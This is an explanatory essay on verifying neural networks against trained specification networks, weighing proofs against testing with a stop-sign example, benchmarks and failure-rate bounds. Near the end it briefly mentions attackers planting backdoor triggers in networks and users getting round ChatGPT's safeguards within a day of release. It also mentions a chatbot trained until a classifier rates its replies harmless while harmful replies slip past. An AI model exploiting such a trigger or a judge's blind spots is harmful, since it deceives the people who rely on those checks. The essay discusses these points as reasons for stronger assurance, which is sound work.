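# Whether verifying against a neural specification adds assurance beyond testing

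## What is a neural specification, and what does a proof against one establish?

A neural specification is a logical requirement on a computer system that contains the output of a trained neural network as one of its terms. Engineers use one when they have no mathematical definition of the property they want to prove. In the standard example, a car's network turns images from the front camera into commands, and the car should slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. Nobody has a formula for "a stop sign is in view", so *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) proposed training another network to detect stop signs and using its output in place of the formula.

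The driving network, f, is the system under verification, and the stop-sign detector, g, is the specification network. People care about the true property, which is that a stop sign is in front of the car. The output of g is a proxy for that property and, like any trained detector's output, is sometimes wrong.

### Testing, verification and validation

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as claimed. For neural networks, that evidence usually comes from testing. For example, an engineer gathers ten thousand camera images, asks people to mark the ones with a stop sign, runs f on those and counts how often it outputs something other than "decelerate". Because people supplied the labels, the count is direct evidence about the true property. But it covers only the images in the collection, and any claim about other images is a statistical inference.

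Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including images that nobody has taken. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem for a neural network f as deciding, given a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs, whether Q(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. A program called a prover tries either to find a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or to establish that none exists.

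A proof against a specification shows that the system meets the requirement as written. Checking that the requirement expresses what people meant is a separate task, called validation. An engineer may be able to validate a simple requirement ("the output lies between 0 and 1") in a minute by reading it. Reading a neural specification is not enough to validate it. The rule "if g outputs yes, brake" is easy to understand, but whether the network g outputs yes at the right moments depends on thousands of trained weights.

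The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to hold in the real world. In the stop-sign case, it includes g and several less obvious items.

### Why the property cannot be written over pixels

Researchers mostly prove properties that avoid the difficulty. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that use five measurements, such as distances, angles and speeds, to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's engineers could write that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Every phrase in that rule translates into a numerical range.

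For images, the most popular property to verify is robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a given picture by at most ε never changes the output of f. This property is precisely defined, but proving it doesn't show that the output is correct.

"Brake when there is a stop sign" is a different sort of requirement, because a single pixel value carries almost no information about signs. A formula for it would have to describe, in terms of pixel values, every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. Xie and colleagues observe that anyone who had such a formula could implement it as a detector and would not need machine learning. Bollig (2026) makes the same point in *Verification of Neural Networks* about writing down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat.

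This is an argument from experience, and nobody offers it as an impossibility theorem. In a literal sense a trained detector *is* a formula over pixels, with a great many coefficients. What engineers lack is a formula that a person can read and recognise as a definition of a stop sign. The neural specification uses the unreadable one:

> for all x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Both networks take the same image x. The engineer may train the specification network g. Xie and colleagues also imagine that public repositories could supply specification networks, or that regulators and certifiers such as Germany's TÜV could provide them as references.

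In this formula g is an input predicate, which classifies the situation f is in without using f's output. A specification network can also be an output judge, which classifies what f has produced. If f is a chatbot that gives medical advice, g might label each reply harmful or harmless, and the requirement becomes "for all x: g(f(x)) = harmless". In both roles the dangerous error is a miss, where g indicates that nothing is required, or that nothing is wrong, when something is. If g misses a stop sign, the formula does not constrain f's output for that image, so a proof of the formula establishes nothing about that output.

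### How a prover handles two networks

The method that Xie and colleagues use goes by the name of deductive verification, and it starts by turning each network into a list of equations. Every neuron gets a variable. The constraint for a neuron states that its variable equals the weighted sum of the variables in the layer before, passed through the neuron's activation function. For the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, that comes to

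> Y = Σ w·X′, and (if Y ≤ 0 then X = 0), and (if Y > 0 then X = Y)

where the X′ are the outputs of the previous layer, the w are the weights, and X is the neuron's own output. All these constraints together describe f exactly, in the sense that any assignment of numbers satisfying them is a correct run of f on some input.

The prover's user then does the same for g and adds constraints that force the two networks to share one input image. Next comes the requirement, in negated form: g(x) = yes *and* f(x) ≠ decelerate. The prover searches for numbers that satisfy the whole collection at once. If it finds some, the values of the input variables spell out a counterexample, an image on which g outputs yes and f does not brake. If no such numbers exist, the collection is unsatisfiable and the requirement holds for every image in the set. (The theorem in which Xie and colleagues sum this up has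 "satisfiable" where the argument needs "unsatisfiable", and a sentence just before it drops a negation; their background section states the rule correctly.)

In a toy example, the "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1, the share of red in the picture. The specification g has one neuron, u = max(0, x − 0.6), and outputs yes when u is above zero. The network f also has one neuron, v = max(0, x − 0.5), and outputs "decelerate" when v is above zero. The negated requirement is u > 0 and v = 0, which needs x to be above 0.6 and at most 0.5. No number is both, so the requirement is proved. If the 0.5 in f were 0.7 instead, any x above 0.6 and up to 0.7 would satisfy the negated requirement, and the prover might return x = 0.65 as a counterexample.

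In the version with the successful proof, real stop signs might start at a red share of 0.45. The car would then fail to brake for stop signs with a red share between 0.45 and 0.5. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only images for which g outputs yes, and g outputs yes only above 0.6.

The search is harder in a real network because each ReLU neuron can be in either of two states, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. To avoid checking these one by one, the strongest current provers usually compute bounds on what each layer can output over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the provers split the problem into cases and compute new bounds for each. Sometimes they run out of time first, so "undecided" is a third possible result.

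The procedure is the same whichever network is the specification, because the prover receives two sets of equations of the same kind and processes them in the same way.

### The first experiment

Xie and colleagues believed they were the first to propose this kind of verification, and they built a tool for it by extending Marabou, an existing prover, to accept several networks in one problem. They tried it on handwritten digits from MNIST and on the first ten of the 43 types of traffic sign in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). They shrank the sign images to 16 × 16 pixels to keep the proofs tractable. The networks were tiny, with at most about a hundred hidden neurons each.

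They checked three requirements. The first has the same form as the stop-sign rule: if g, a detector for a single class c, outputs yes, then f must assign the image to c. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs digits well and most other pictures badly, so a small reconstruction error is a rough sign that an image resembles the training data. Whenever the error is at most ε and f assigns the image to class c, the confidence of f must exceed a threshold δ. The third is that the outputs of f and a second classifier of the same kind must differ by at most ε.

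The experiment had 2,200 verification tasks, covering ten classes, ten values of ε, twenty values of δ and five repetitions with different networks. Each task had a time limit of 1,800 seconds on a laptop-class processor.

| Requirement on f | Specification network g | Tasks | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If g detects class c, f outputs c | Detector for one class | 100 | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved for every f |
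| If the image resembles the training data and f outputs c, the confidence of f exceeds δ | Autoencoder | 2,000 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Outputs of f and g differ by at most ε | Another classifier | 100 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

On MNIST, every task that finished ended in a counterexample. On the traffic signs, every system satisfied the detector requirement and failed the other two. By the experiment's figures, 50 of 2,200 proof attempts succeeded, all on very small images.

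The failures are less damning than they look, because Xie and colleagues did not train their networks to satisfy any of the requirements and said they aimed to show that the method runs on existing tools. The successes also call for some caution. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the successes, but they did not test this. A requirement of this form also holds trivially if g never outputs yes.

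In the confidence requirement, the autoencoder acts as a filter, so an image counts only if it resembles the training data. When Xie and colleagues removed the filter and ran the original Marabou on the same MNIST networks, the counterexamples were often random noise, and they could not find any that looked close to a real digit. With the filter, the counterexamples became recognisable, and the paper prints two of them. Xie and colleagues judged this by eye on selected pictures and did not count how many would pass as digits. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to use the results, because learning that a digit classifier lacks confidence on random noise gives its developer very little to repair.

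Recognisable counterexamples have another use when g is a detector. If the prover returns an image on which g outputs yes and f does not brake, either network may be at fault, and a person can often tell which by looking at the image.

### From a modified prover to a common standard

In 2022, a specification with two networks needed a specially modified tool. Most provers read problems in a shared format, VNN-LIB, whose first version could refer to only one network. Users usually got around this by merging the networks into one file first. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the prover then checks the merged file rather than the files that will run in the product.

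The new version of the format, published in May 2026, lets a query declare several networks and state constraints that link them. A stop-sign query would declare f and g, each with an image as input, and assert that the two images are equal, pixel by pixel. It would also assert that g scores "yes" above "no" and that f scores some other command above "decelerate". The query describes a counterexample, so if the prover reports it unsatisfiable, the requirement is proved.

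*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform that still uses merging. The user writes a property over any number of networks in a readable high-level language, and the platform automatically builds part of that property into a new network that unmodified provers can process. The specification is easier to check by eye, but the user has to trust one more translation.

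The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, caught on quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every benchmark in that year's main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and that the tools could handle most of these, falling back on the old format for constructs they didn't support.

One of those benchmarks verifies a network against the output of another. It uses a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator takes a distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a road with a vehicle at that distance ahead. The discriminator takes the image and outputs a score for how real it looks and an estimate of the distance to the vehicle. In the terms used above, the generator is f and the discriminator is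 g, an output judge. Each task fixes a small range for the requested distance and for each of the other four inputs. The verifier must determine whether the discriminator's distance estimate always stays within a range slightly wider than the one for the requested distance, with the same centre.

The two best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each proved 8 of the 21 tasks, found counterexamples to 12 and left one undecided. The networks were far larger than those of 2022, and some were vision transformers, so the technique is clearly no longer limited to toy networks. The eight proofs establish that the generator and the discriminator agree. The true property is that the picture really shows a vehicle at the requested distance, and the proofs rely on the discriminator for that.

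Two of the people who proposed this benchmark have used a generator for a different purpose, to stand in for the outside world. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak consider the requirement that all images with a car five metres ahead lead to the estimate "five metres". They see no clear way to state this mathematically, because the set of such images depends on the weather, the look of the car and everything else on the road. So they replace the camera with a trained generator and prove properties that hold for all the images it can produce. The generator takes the place of P, the condition on inputs, while the final safety condition is an ordinary one about the state of the vehicle. Cai and colleagues state that safety on the generator's images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they present the method as going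 further than simulation and tests.

### What has to be true for the proof to matter

If a prover reports that the stop-sign requirement holds, four things must be correct for that result to apply to a car in traffic.

1. The specification network. Within the stated set of images, g must output yes whenever there is a stop sign. False alarms do less harm here than misses. If g outputs yes on a red billboard, the requirement obliges f to brake for billboards, which makes the proof harder to obtain and the car more hesitant, but takes no real stop sign out of its scope.

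2. The input set. The images that the camera will deliver must belong to the set over which the prover searched. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise mathematical description. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training images, and a proof over those regions does not extend to the space between them.

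3. The encoding. The equations must describe the networks that run in the car. Alberti and colleagues note that engineers often rescale images at run time, outside the network file, so that a proof about the file may concern differently scaled inputs. Arithmetic is another source of mismatch. Many provers treat networks as functions on exact real numbers, while the hardware rounds. VNN-LIB 2.0 does not remove this gap, but a user who accepts real-number reasoning now has to declare it in the query.

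4. The prover. When a prover returns a counterexample, anyone can run both networks on the image and see whether it is genuine, and the competition's organisers do exactly that. The answer "there is none" comes with nothing comparable to run, and provers do make mistakes: in the 2026 contest eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name it as a longer-term goal that provers should have to write out their proofs. A proof checker, a small separate program, could then go through each one step by step.

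## What is the objection that such a proof only moves trust to another model?

Suppose a prover has correctly shown that f outputs "decelerate" on every image for which g outputs yes. A critic can accept the proof and still ask why anyone should believe that the car brakes for stop signs. That belief depends on g detecting the signs, and g is also a trained network, so an engineer who wanted a reason to trust f now needs a reason to trust g.

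In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection to a research programme called guaranteed safe AI: "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the programme's three parts. A world model predicts mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Hatfield-Dodds answers that somebody then has to show that the world model matches the world, and recommends spending the time on threat modelling instead, by listing the dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't happen.

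Andrew Dickson makes a related case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. The lander's engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software. Nora Ammann quotes this example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she replies to both critics.

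Neither critic targets specification networks in particular, but the objection also applies to them. In one respect it is stronger, because a world model, unlike a specification network, can be a set of equations that a physicist can read and criticise.

### The argument in premises

For the stop-sign requirement, the objection runs as follows.

1. A proof that f brakes whenever g outputs yes supports a claim about stop signs only to the extent that g outputs yes when a stop sign is in view.
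2. A successful proof gives no evidence that g does so. The prover takes g as given and would process a network with random weights in the same way.
3. Like f, g is a trained network. It is liable to the same kinds of error, and nobody can rule them out by reading it.
4. Confidence in g must therefore come from somewhere else: from tests on labelled images, or from a proof against some further specification.
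5. If it comes from tests, the proof's support for the claim about stop signs is no stronger than those tests. If it comes from a further specification that contains a trained network, premises 1 to 4 apply to that network.

It follows that the proof replaces a need to trust f with a need to trust g.

Premises 1 and 2 are nearly points of logic. Premise 2 covers only successful proofs, because when a proof fails, a person who looks at the counterexample may see that g is the network at fault. Defenders of neural specifications mostly attack premise 3, which is an empirical claim. They argue that g can be smaller than f, have an easier task, be easier to inspect, or err on different images.

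*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that the same condition applies to AI systems in general, because honest use of a sound prover requires the verified specification to represent what people want. A system can pass every check against a substitute score and still fail to meet the real objective.

### Three conclusions of different strength

The argument does establish its mildest conclusion, that the proof moves trust without eliminating it. But this is true of any proof about the physical world, and moving trust can be worthwhile.

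Hatfield-Dodds criticised a proposal for provably safe DNA synthesis machines, arguing that nobody knows enough biology to prove a sequence harmless to humans. In the comments on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that nobody had meant to prove that. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse everything else. The board, rather than the prover, would then have to answer the hard question of which sequences are harmful. But people could read and amend the list, and a proof would show that the machine makes nothing outside it.

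The stronger conclusion that the engineer has gained no assurance at all needs an extra premise, that g is no easier to trust on stop signs than f is. If g misses far fewer signs than f was previously known to miss, the proof does add assurance, and how much depends on the miss rates. Developers can also reuse a specification, which, as Ammann points out, spreads the work of producing it over many models. A carmaker could validate one detector thoroughly and use it for every new version of f, each of which would otherwise need its own large test, but every version would then share that detector's blind spots.

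The same objection applies to automated testing. A tester who generates a million new road images still needs someone or something to decide which ones contain a stop sign. If the tester uses g for this, the tests leave out any stop sign g misses, just as the proof does. Having people label the images avoids this problem, but they can label only a limited number.

The harshest conclusion is that the proof leaves everyone worse off than testing would, because the word "proof" gives people false confidence. This claim about behavior goes back at least to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), who argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. They imagine a programmer whose verifier prints "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows the program is provably correct, but doesn't know within what limits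 it will work or what happens beyond them. They warn of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who feel sure that a structure cannot fail remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly.

Their evidence is a remark by the designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification. The designers wrote that they had made no special provisions for run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. The admission is striking, but it is a single case, and the paper reports no accident that followed from it.

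Loose wording about neural specifications is easy to find. After introducing the formula with g, Xie and colleagues write that "our original property P now amounts to a simple constraint" on the two networks. This is inaccurate because P was about stop signs and the constraint is about the output of g. A careful reader will not be misled, since the same paper calls specification networks proxies, but someone who sees only a certificate with "stops at stop signs: proved" on it might be.

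The guaranteed-safe programme, however, still includes safeguards. Ammann describes monitors that watch a deployed system and switch to a cautious backup when observations depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the post, calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee". But the monitoring also suggests that the people using the word don't take it literally when they design systems, which is some evidence against the Titanic effect here.

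Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on verification, thought that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions. In a note on his *Letter to the Editor* about their paper, he complains that they compared sensible engineering without verification to an unrealistic view of verification held only by naive proponents, though he concedes there were quite a few of those. Today, the charge of false confidence similarly applies only to people who report a proof about g as a proof about stop signs, and reporting the proof accurately is enough to answer it.

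### When the reasoning is circular

Verifying against a specification network is circular only in some cases. Suppose that f fails to brake for faded stop signs, and a team that lacks labelled images trains g on the outputs of f, counting an image as a stop sign if f brakes for it. Then g learns to output no for faded signs. The requirement that f brake whenever g outputs yes doesn't apply to those images, so the prover may well report success. This proof would show only that f agrees with a network trained to imitate it.

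Validation can also make the argument circular. If engineers train g separately but judge it by how often it agrees with f, treating each disagreement as a fault in g, they are again using f as evidence for f.

De Millo and colleagues saw this difficulty in ordinary software. They wrote that a proof that a program fits its specification has value "only if the specifications and the program are independently derived", and they saw that normal work erodes this independence. When a program fails, someone changes it with the specification in mind, or changes the specification in light of the failure. With two networks, one of them is retrained after each counterexample until the prover finds no more, so their eventual agreement is partly a result of the retraining. De Millo and colleagues did not think the remedy was to stop revising, which they called a position of incredible poverty. To avoid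 systematic errors, Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings.

Training f to satisfy g causes a further problem, even when g has an independent origin. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system is optimised against that measure. If developers train a chatbot until g labels its replies harmless, some of the improvement may consist of harmful replies that g fails to recognise. The miss rate measured on ordinary replies would then understate how often g misses harmful replies from the trained chatbot.

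If g has its own training data and its own test set, with labels from people, then verifying against g is not circular, but it could still lead to a regress. Checking g requires a standard, and if that standard is another trained network, it needs a check too. The regress is fatal only if it never reaches anything that people can examine for themselves, and a set of human labels is one possible stopping place.

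If the checks do stop somewhere, all that remains of the objection is that trust has moved to g and to whatever evidence supports g. Whether that is an improvement depends on that evidence.

### The older dispute over program verification

The concern that a proof only moves trust elsewhere was familiar long before neural networks. De Millo and colleagues raised what they called a fundamental logical objection to verification: the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must itself be informal. Their paper opens with a remark by the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who ascribes to Descartes the question of how someone who offers a precise definition for a vague intuitive feeling intends to show that the two are the same.

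In 1979 the informal step was a person writing a formula, whereas with a specification network, people label images and a training procedure fits weights to the labels. This still involves thousands of small human judgements, but they don't produce a statement that anyone can compare with the original intention.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different difficulty in *Program verification: the very idea* (1988). He held that mathematicians can verify an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not a program, which causes events in a physical machine. On this view, a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform "is not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer was worried about the gap between a proof and the machine that runs the program, which exists whether or not a specification contains a neural network. The objection to g comes more directly from De Millo and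 colleagues.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, defenders of verification replied that Fetzer had misdescribed their goal, which was never an absolute guarantee. A reply more relevant to neural specifications is Ladkin (2019), a mailing-list message headed *Fetzer*, which observes that verifying a program means comparing it with some specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single step of logic proves that the program meets it. Verification is therefore clearly possible, but the example also shows how little a correct proof may establish. A braking requirement whose g never outputs yes is just as empty, though this isn't obvious from reading it.

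In their 1979 paper, De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program. That has not held up, and Ammann can cite seL4, a fully verified microkernel (the central part of an operating system), against it. But De Millo and colleagues' worry about specifications never depended on that prediction. As provers improve, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the specification.

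### The reply that every method rests on assumptions

Defenders can answer that the same objection applies to other specifications and to testing. Somebody has to validate even a specification written in plain algebra, and testing has its own assumptions, such as that the test images resemble what the system will encounter on the road. Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models in this way. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to their approach.

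They add that the result can account for the model's own uncertainty. In their simple example, a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps according to that model, it should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 0.90. However, the calculation is only as good as the value of ε, which for a trained network would have to come from tests.

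The usual reply is that people can at least read a written specification. An engineer, pilot or regulator can read the collision-avoidance rule for ACAS Xu and object to it. Ammann relies on this advantage to defend the guaranteed-safe approach, whose specifications are meant to be explicit and open to audit by different people. She contrasts them with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles but it remains unclear how those principles will affect the model's behaviour. A specification network has the same defect. Ammann also doubts that the guaranteed-safe approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. Her defence therefore does little to support a requirement such as "g labels every reply harmless".

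Readable specifications have limits too. De Millo and colleagues point out that the specifications of real systems fill volumes, that nobody believes they are complete, and that they are often about as large as the systems themselves. The French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates. Still, a clerk who doubts one of those rates can look it up and correct it without touching the rest. When g misses a sign, an engineer has no such line to correct, and retraining g may repair that miss but introduce others.

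The reply about explicit assumptions still partly holds for g. "Within this set of images, g outputs yes whenever a stop sign is in view" is an explicit assumption. Anyone with the file for g can look for images that refute it, and a regulator can publish the ones it finds. But nobody can confirm the assumption by reading g, as they could confirm a written rule.

### Where neural specifications rank

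Dalrymple and colleagues place ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7. The right-hand column below, added here, shows where each kind of specification gets its meaning.

| Level | Specification | Source of its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system's safety | Their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Plain language that a black-box AI system interprets | The text and the weights of that system |
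| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The formulas |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with uninterpreted neural parts for some human concepts | The formulas and the weights of the neural parts |
| 5 | Specifications that AI composes from parts, all audited by people | The audited parts |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety properties | The formulas |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | The encoding |

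The stop-sign requirement belongs at level 4, above the hand-written rules for ACAS Xu at level 3. The objection makes this order look odd, because people can read the level 3 specification but not the level 4 one. However, Dalrymple and colleagues rank each approach by how much safety it would provide "if successfully implemented", and a successful level 4 specification is one whose neural parts correctly identify stop signs, or harm. Such a specification deserves its higher rank because it covers dangers that no limited hand-written rule can cover.

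The objection concerns the "if". The order holds as a ranking of what each approach could achieve, but levels 3 and 4 should swap places in a ranking of how confident an engineer can be today that the specification means what it should. Dalrymple and colleagues give some support for this elsewhere in the same paper, where they call it a serious issue that people usually can't interpret reward models, which are networks trained to represent human preferences. Their separate scale for world models, which runs from 0 to 5, also places a trained black-box simulator at only level 1.

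Level 4's place above level 2 is easier to justify. A reader can follow the logic of the requirement "if g outputs yes, f brakes", and only what counts as a stop sign is hidden in g's weights. When an AI system interprets a plain-language rule, its entire interpretation is hidden. This difference shrinks as the neural part determines more of what the specification means. "For every x, g labels f(x) harmless" is a logical formula, but what it requires depends almost entirely on g. If g is a language model with a written policy in its prompt, the specification fits the descriptions of level 2 and level 4 equally well.

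### Learned standards and learned witnesses

The objection doesn't apply to every proof that involves a second network. In one task from the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, a network predicts settings for an electric power grid, and a second component calculates how far those settings violate physical limits. The benchmark's designers put this component into the network file because the older specification format could not express sines and cosines, but it computes known formulas that an electrical engineer can check. The objection applies to g because g learned its definition from examples, not because it is a network.

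Even a second learned network can be harmless if it helps the prover and does not define the goal. The competition's cersyve benchmark consists of nine control tasks in which a controller must keep a system within safe limits. A trained network called a safety certificate marks out a supposedly safe region of states. The prover must then establish two written conditions for every state within stated bounds. Constraint satisfaction means that no state in the region breaks the safety limits, and forward invariance means that a system inside the region is still inside it after the next step. If both hold, a system that starts in the region never breaks the limits.

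For example, suppose a cart at position x must stay between −1 and 1, and its controller halves x at every step. The certificate marks the region from −0.8 to 0.8. Every position in that region is within the limits, and halving it gives a position between −0.4 and 0.4, which is also in the region, so both conditions hold. If bad training had produced a certificate that marked the region from −1.3 to 1.3, the prover would return a counterexample such as x = 1.2, which is in the region but outside the limits.

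A certificate of this kind is a learned witness, meaning evidence for a claim that people have stated independently of it. A specification network is a learned standard, because its output determines what the claim means. A faulty witness makes the proof fail, whereas a faulty standard can let the proof succeed while the car drives past a stop sign. Nobody has to trust a witness, just as nobody has to trust a mathematician whose proof has been checked. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, however opaque the system that found it. A witness that marks no states satisfies both conditions but is useless, so users also have to check how large the region is.

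The same holds for a neural Lyapunov function, a network that assigns each state a number resembling its energy. If the number is lowest at the target state and falls along every path towards it, the system will settle there. A prover can check those conditions, so nobody has to trust the network. Another benchmark in the competition checks them for a drone that moves in two dimensions, but its designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small trained network so that provers would only have to handle ReLU functions. The Lyapunov function is still only a witness, but the proof now depends on a learned model of the drone, so Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about world models applies to that model. Engineers can at least compare it with the equations it replaced.

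A specification can also contain a learned standard that goes unnoticed. The competition's safeNLP benchmark tests whether a classifier gives the right label to every point in a box, which looks like a written condition on numbers. To build each box, its designers generated variants of a sentence, some with the language model Vicuna, and used another network to convert them into lists of numbers. The box is the smallest that contains all the results. Whether everything in it deserves the same label depends on whether the variants, including Vicuna's, kept the original sentence's meaning.

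A stop-sign detector cannot be turned into a witness the way a safety certificate can, because a prover would need a written condition that a correct detector satisfies. No such condition exists, which is why g is used.

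## What does the proof add that testing does not, in numbers?

The value of a proof about f and g depends on what the team would have done without it. One alternative is to test f against g by running both networks on many unlabelled frames and counting those where g outputs yes and f does not brake. The proof covers more inputs than these tests do.

The other alternative is to have people label frames and to count how often f fails to brake for a sign that a person can see. The proof covers more inputs than this test does, but it relies on the neural specification to recognize signs, which people do more accurately.

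A failure here is a frame in which a stop sign is in view and f does not brake. In some failures g misses the sign too, and in the rest g detects it but f still does not brake. The proof rules out the second kind entirely, and testing with g as the marker shows that it is rare. Neither method addresses failures in which g misses the sign.

### The failure bound

Once the prover has succeeded, f can fail only on frames that contain a sign and on which g misses it. The probability of a failure therefore cannot exceed the probability of such a frame:

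> P(failure) ≤ P(sign in view) × P(g misses the sign, given that one is in view)

The relation is "at most" because f may brake for some of the signs that g misses. How often it does depends on whether the two networks err on the same images. The bound is for the worst case, in which f brakes for none of the signs that g misses.

The first factor comes from recordings of ordinary driving. Suppose that signs appear in 1% of frames. For the second factor, the team needs images in which people have marked a sign. Suppose it runs g on 150 of these and g misses none. g may still miss some signs in other images. If it missed a share p of all signs, it would get through 150 independent images without a miss with probability (1 − p)¹⁵⁰, which is about 0.048 for p = 2%. A miss rate of 2% or more would therefore have produced at least one miss at least 95% of the time. Statisticians express this by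 saying that the rate is at most 2% with 95% confidence. By a shortcut called the rule of three, the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is at most about 3/n at that confidence, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ and e⁻³ is close to 0.05.

Multiplying the two factors gives 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 2 failures in 10,000 frames.

At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound still allows about seven failing frames in every hour of driving. To lower the bound to one failure in a million frames, the team would have to show that g misses at most one sign in 10,000, which would take 30,000 sign images without a miss. One miss among the original 150 images would have raised the limit on the miss rate from 2% to about 3.1%. The images also have to be independent, and 150 frames from one drive past three signs provide little more evidence than three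 independent images.

### One system and one set of labels

Without the proof, we can run f itself on the same 150 images. If it brakes for all of them, the rule of three limits its failure rate on signs to 2%, and the product is again 2 in 10,000.

The match doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If the requirement holds, f brakes on every image on which g outputs yes, so on any set of sign images f fails to brake at most as often as g misses the sign. Testing f directly on those images never gives a worse bound than testing g and relying on the proof, and it gives a better one whenever f brakes for a sign that g missed. The proof therefore doesn't improve the bound for a single finished system whose developers kept the images out of its training.

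Testing with g as the marker does almost as well as the proof. Suppose the team runs both networks on a million unlabelled frames and finds none on which g outputs yes and f fails to brake. By the rule of three, the team can be 95% confident that such frames make up at most 3 in a million. Adding this to the 2 in 10,000 for g's possible misses gives a bound of 2.03 in 10,000.

| Evidence | Failures per 10,000 frames, at most |
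|---|---|
| Proof, and no misses by g on 150 labelled signs | 2.00 |
| No disagreement in a million unlabelled frames, and no misses by g on 150 labelled signs | 2.03 |
| No failures by f on 150 labelled signs | 2.00 |

(The middle row combines two estimates, each at 95% confidence, so the pair holds with at least 90%.)

Compared with the middle row, the proof removes about 1.5% of the total. Almost all of the rest is doubt about g, which remains because the team has only 150 labels. A team that wants a lower figure should buy labels before it buys computing time for a prover. With 30,000 clean sign images, the share due to g falls to one failure in a million frames, which is less than the 3 in a million from the unlabelled test. But unlabelled frames are cheap, so the team could reduce that share by running more of them.

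These are averages over ordinary driving, and they don't account for people who deliberately try to cause failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason why testing cannot supply a quantifiable guarantee. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour and is cryptographically hard to find without already knowing it. They also note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Suppose a pattern that stops f from braking appears by chance in one frame in a billion. A test on a million random frames has a 0.1% chance of including it. The proof excludes every such pattern on images where g outputs yes, so an attacker has to find an image that makes both networks fail.

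### Versions that come later

Carmakers build dozens of versions of f, tune each one and release the best. They can run every version on the same 150 labelled images, but the 2% claim does not hold when the images are reused this way.

Suppose a team tests 100 versions, each of which fails on 3% of signs. Each version has about a 1% chance of classifying all 150 test images correctly. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is about a 65% chance that at least one does so, and the team would then release that version with the claim that it fails on at most 2% of signs. If all the versions exist before the test, the team can apply a standard correction, which raises the claimed limit to about 4.9% to give 95% confidence about all 100 at once. No simple correction is available once developers look at the images on which f failed and retrain it to fix them, because f may then have learned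 little beyond those 150 images.

The bound through g doesn't have this weakness. The 150 images were used only to measure the share of signs that g misses, and given that share, the inequality holds for every f that passes the proof. Developers can tune version 101 after seeing g's results, or even train it on the 150 images. The figure is still 2 in 10,000 as long as version 101 passes the proof and the frames it processes are like those used to measure g.

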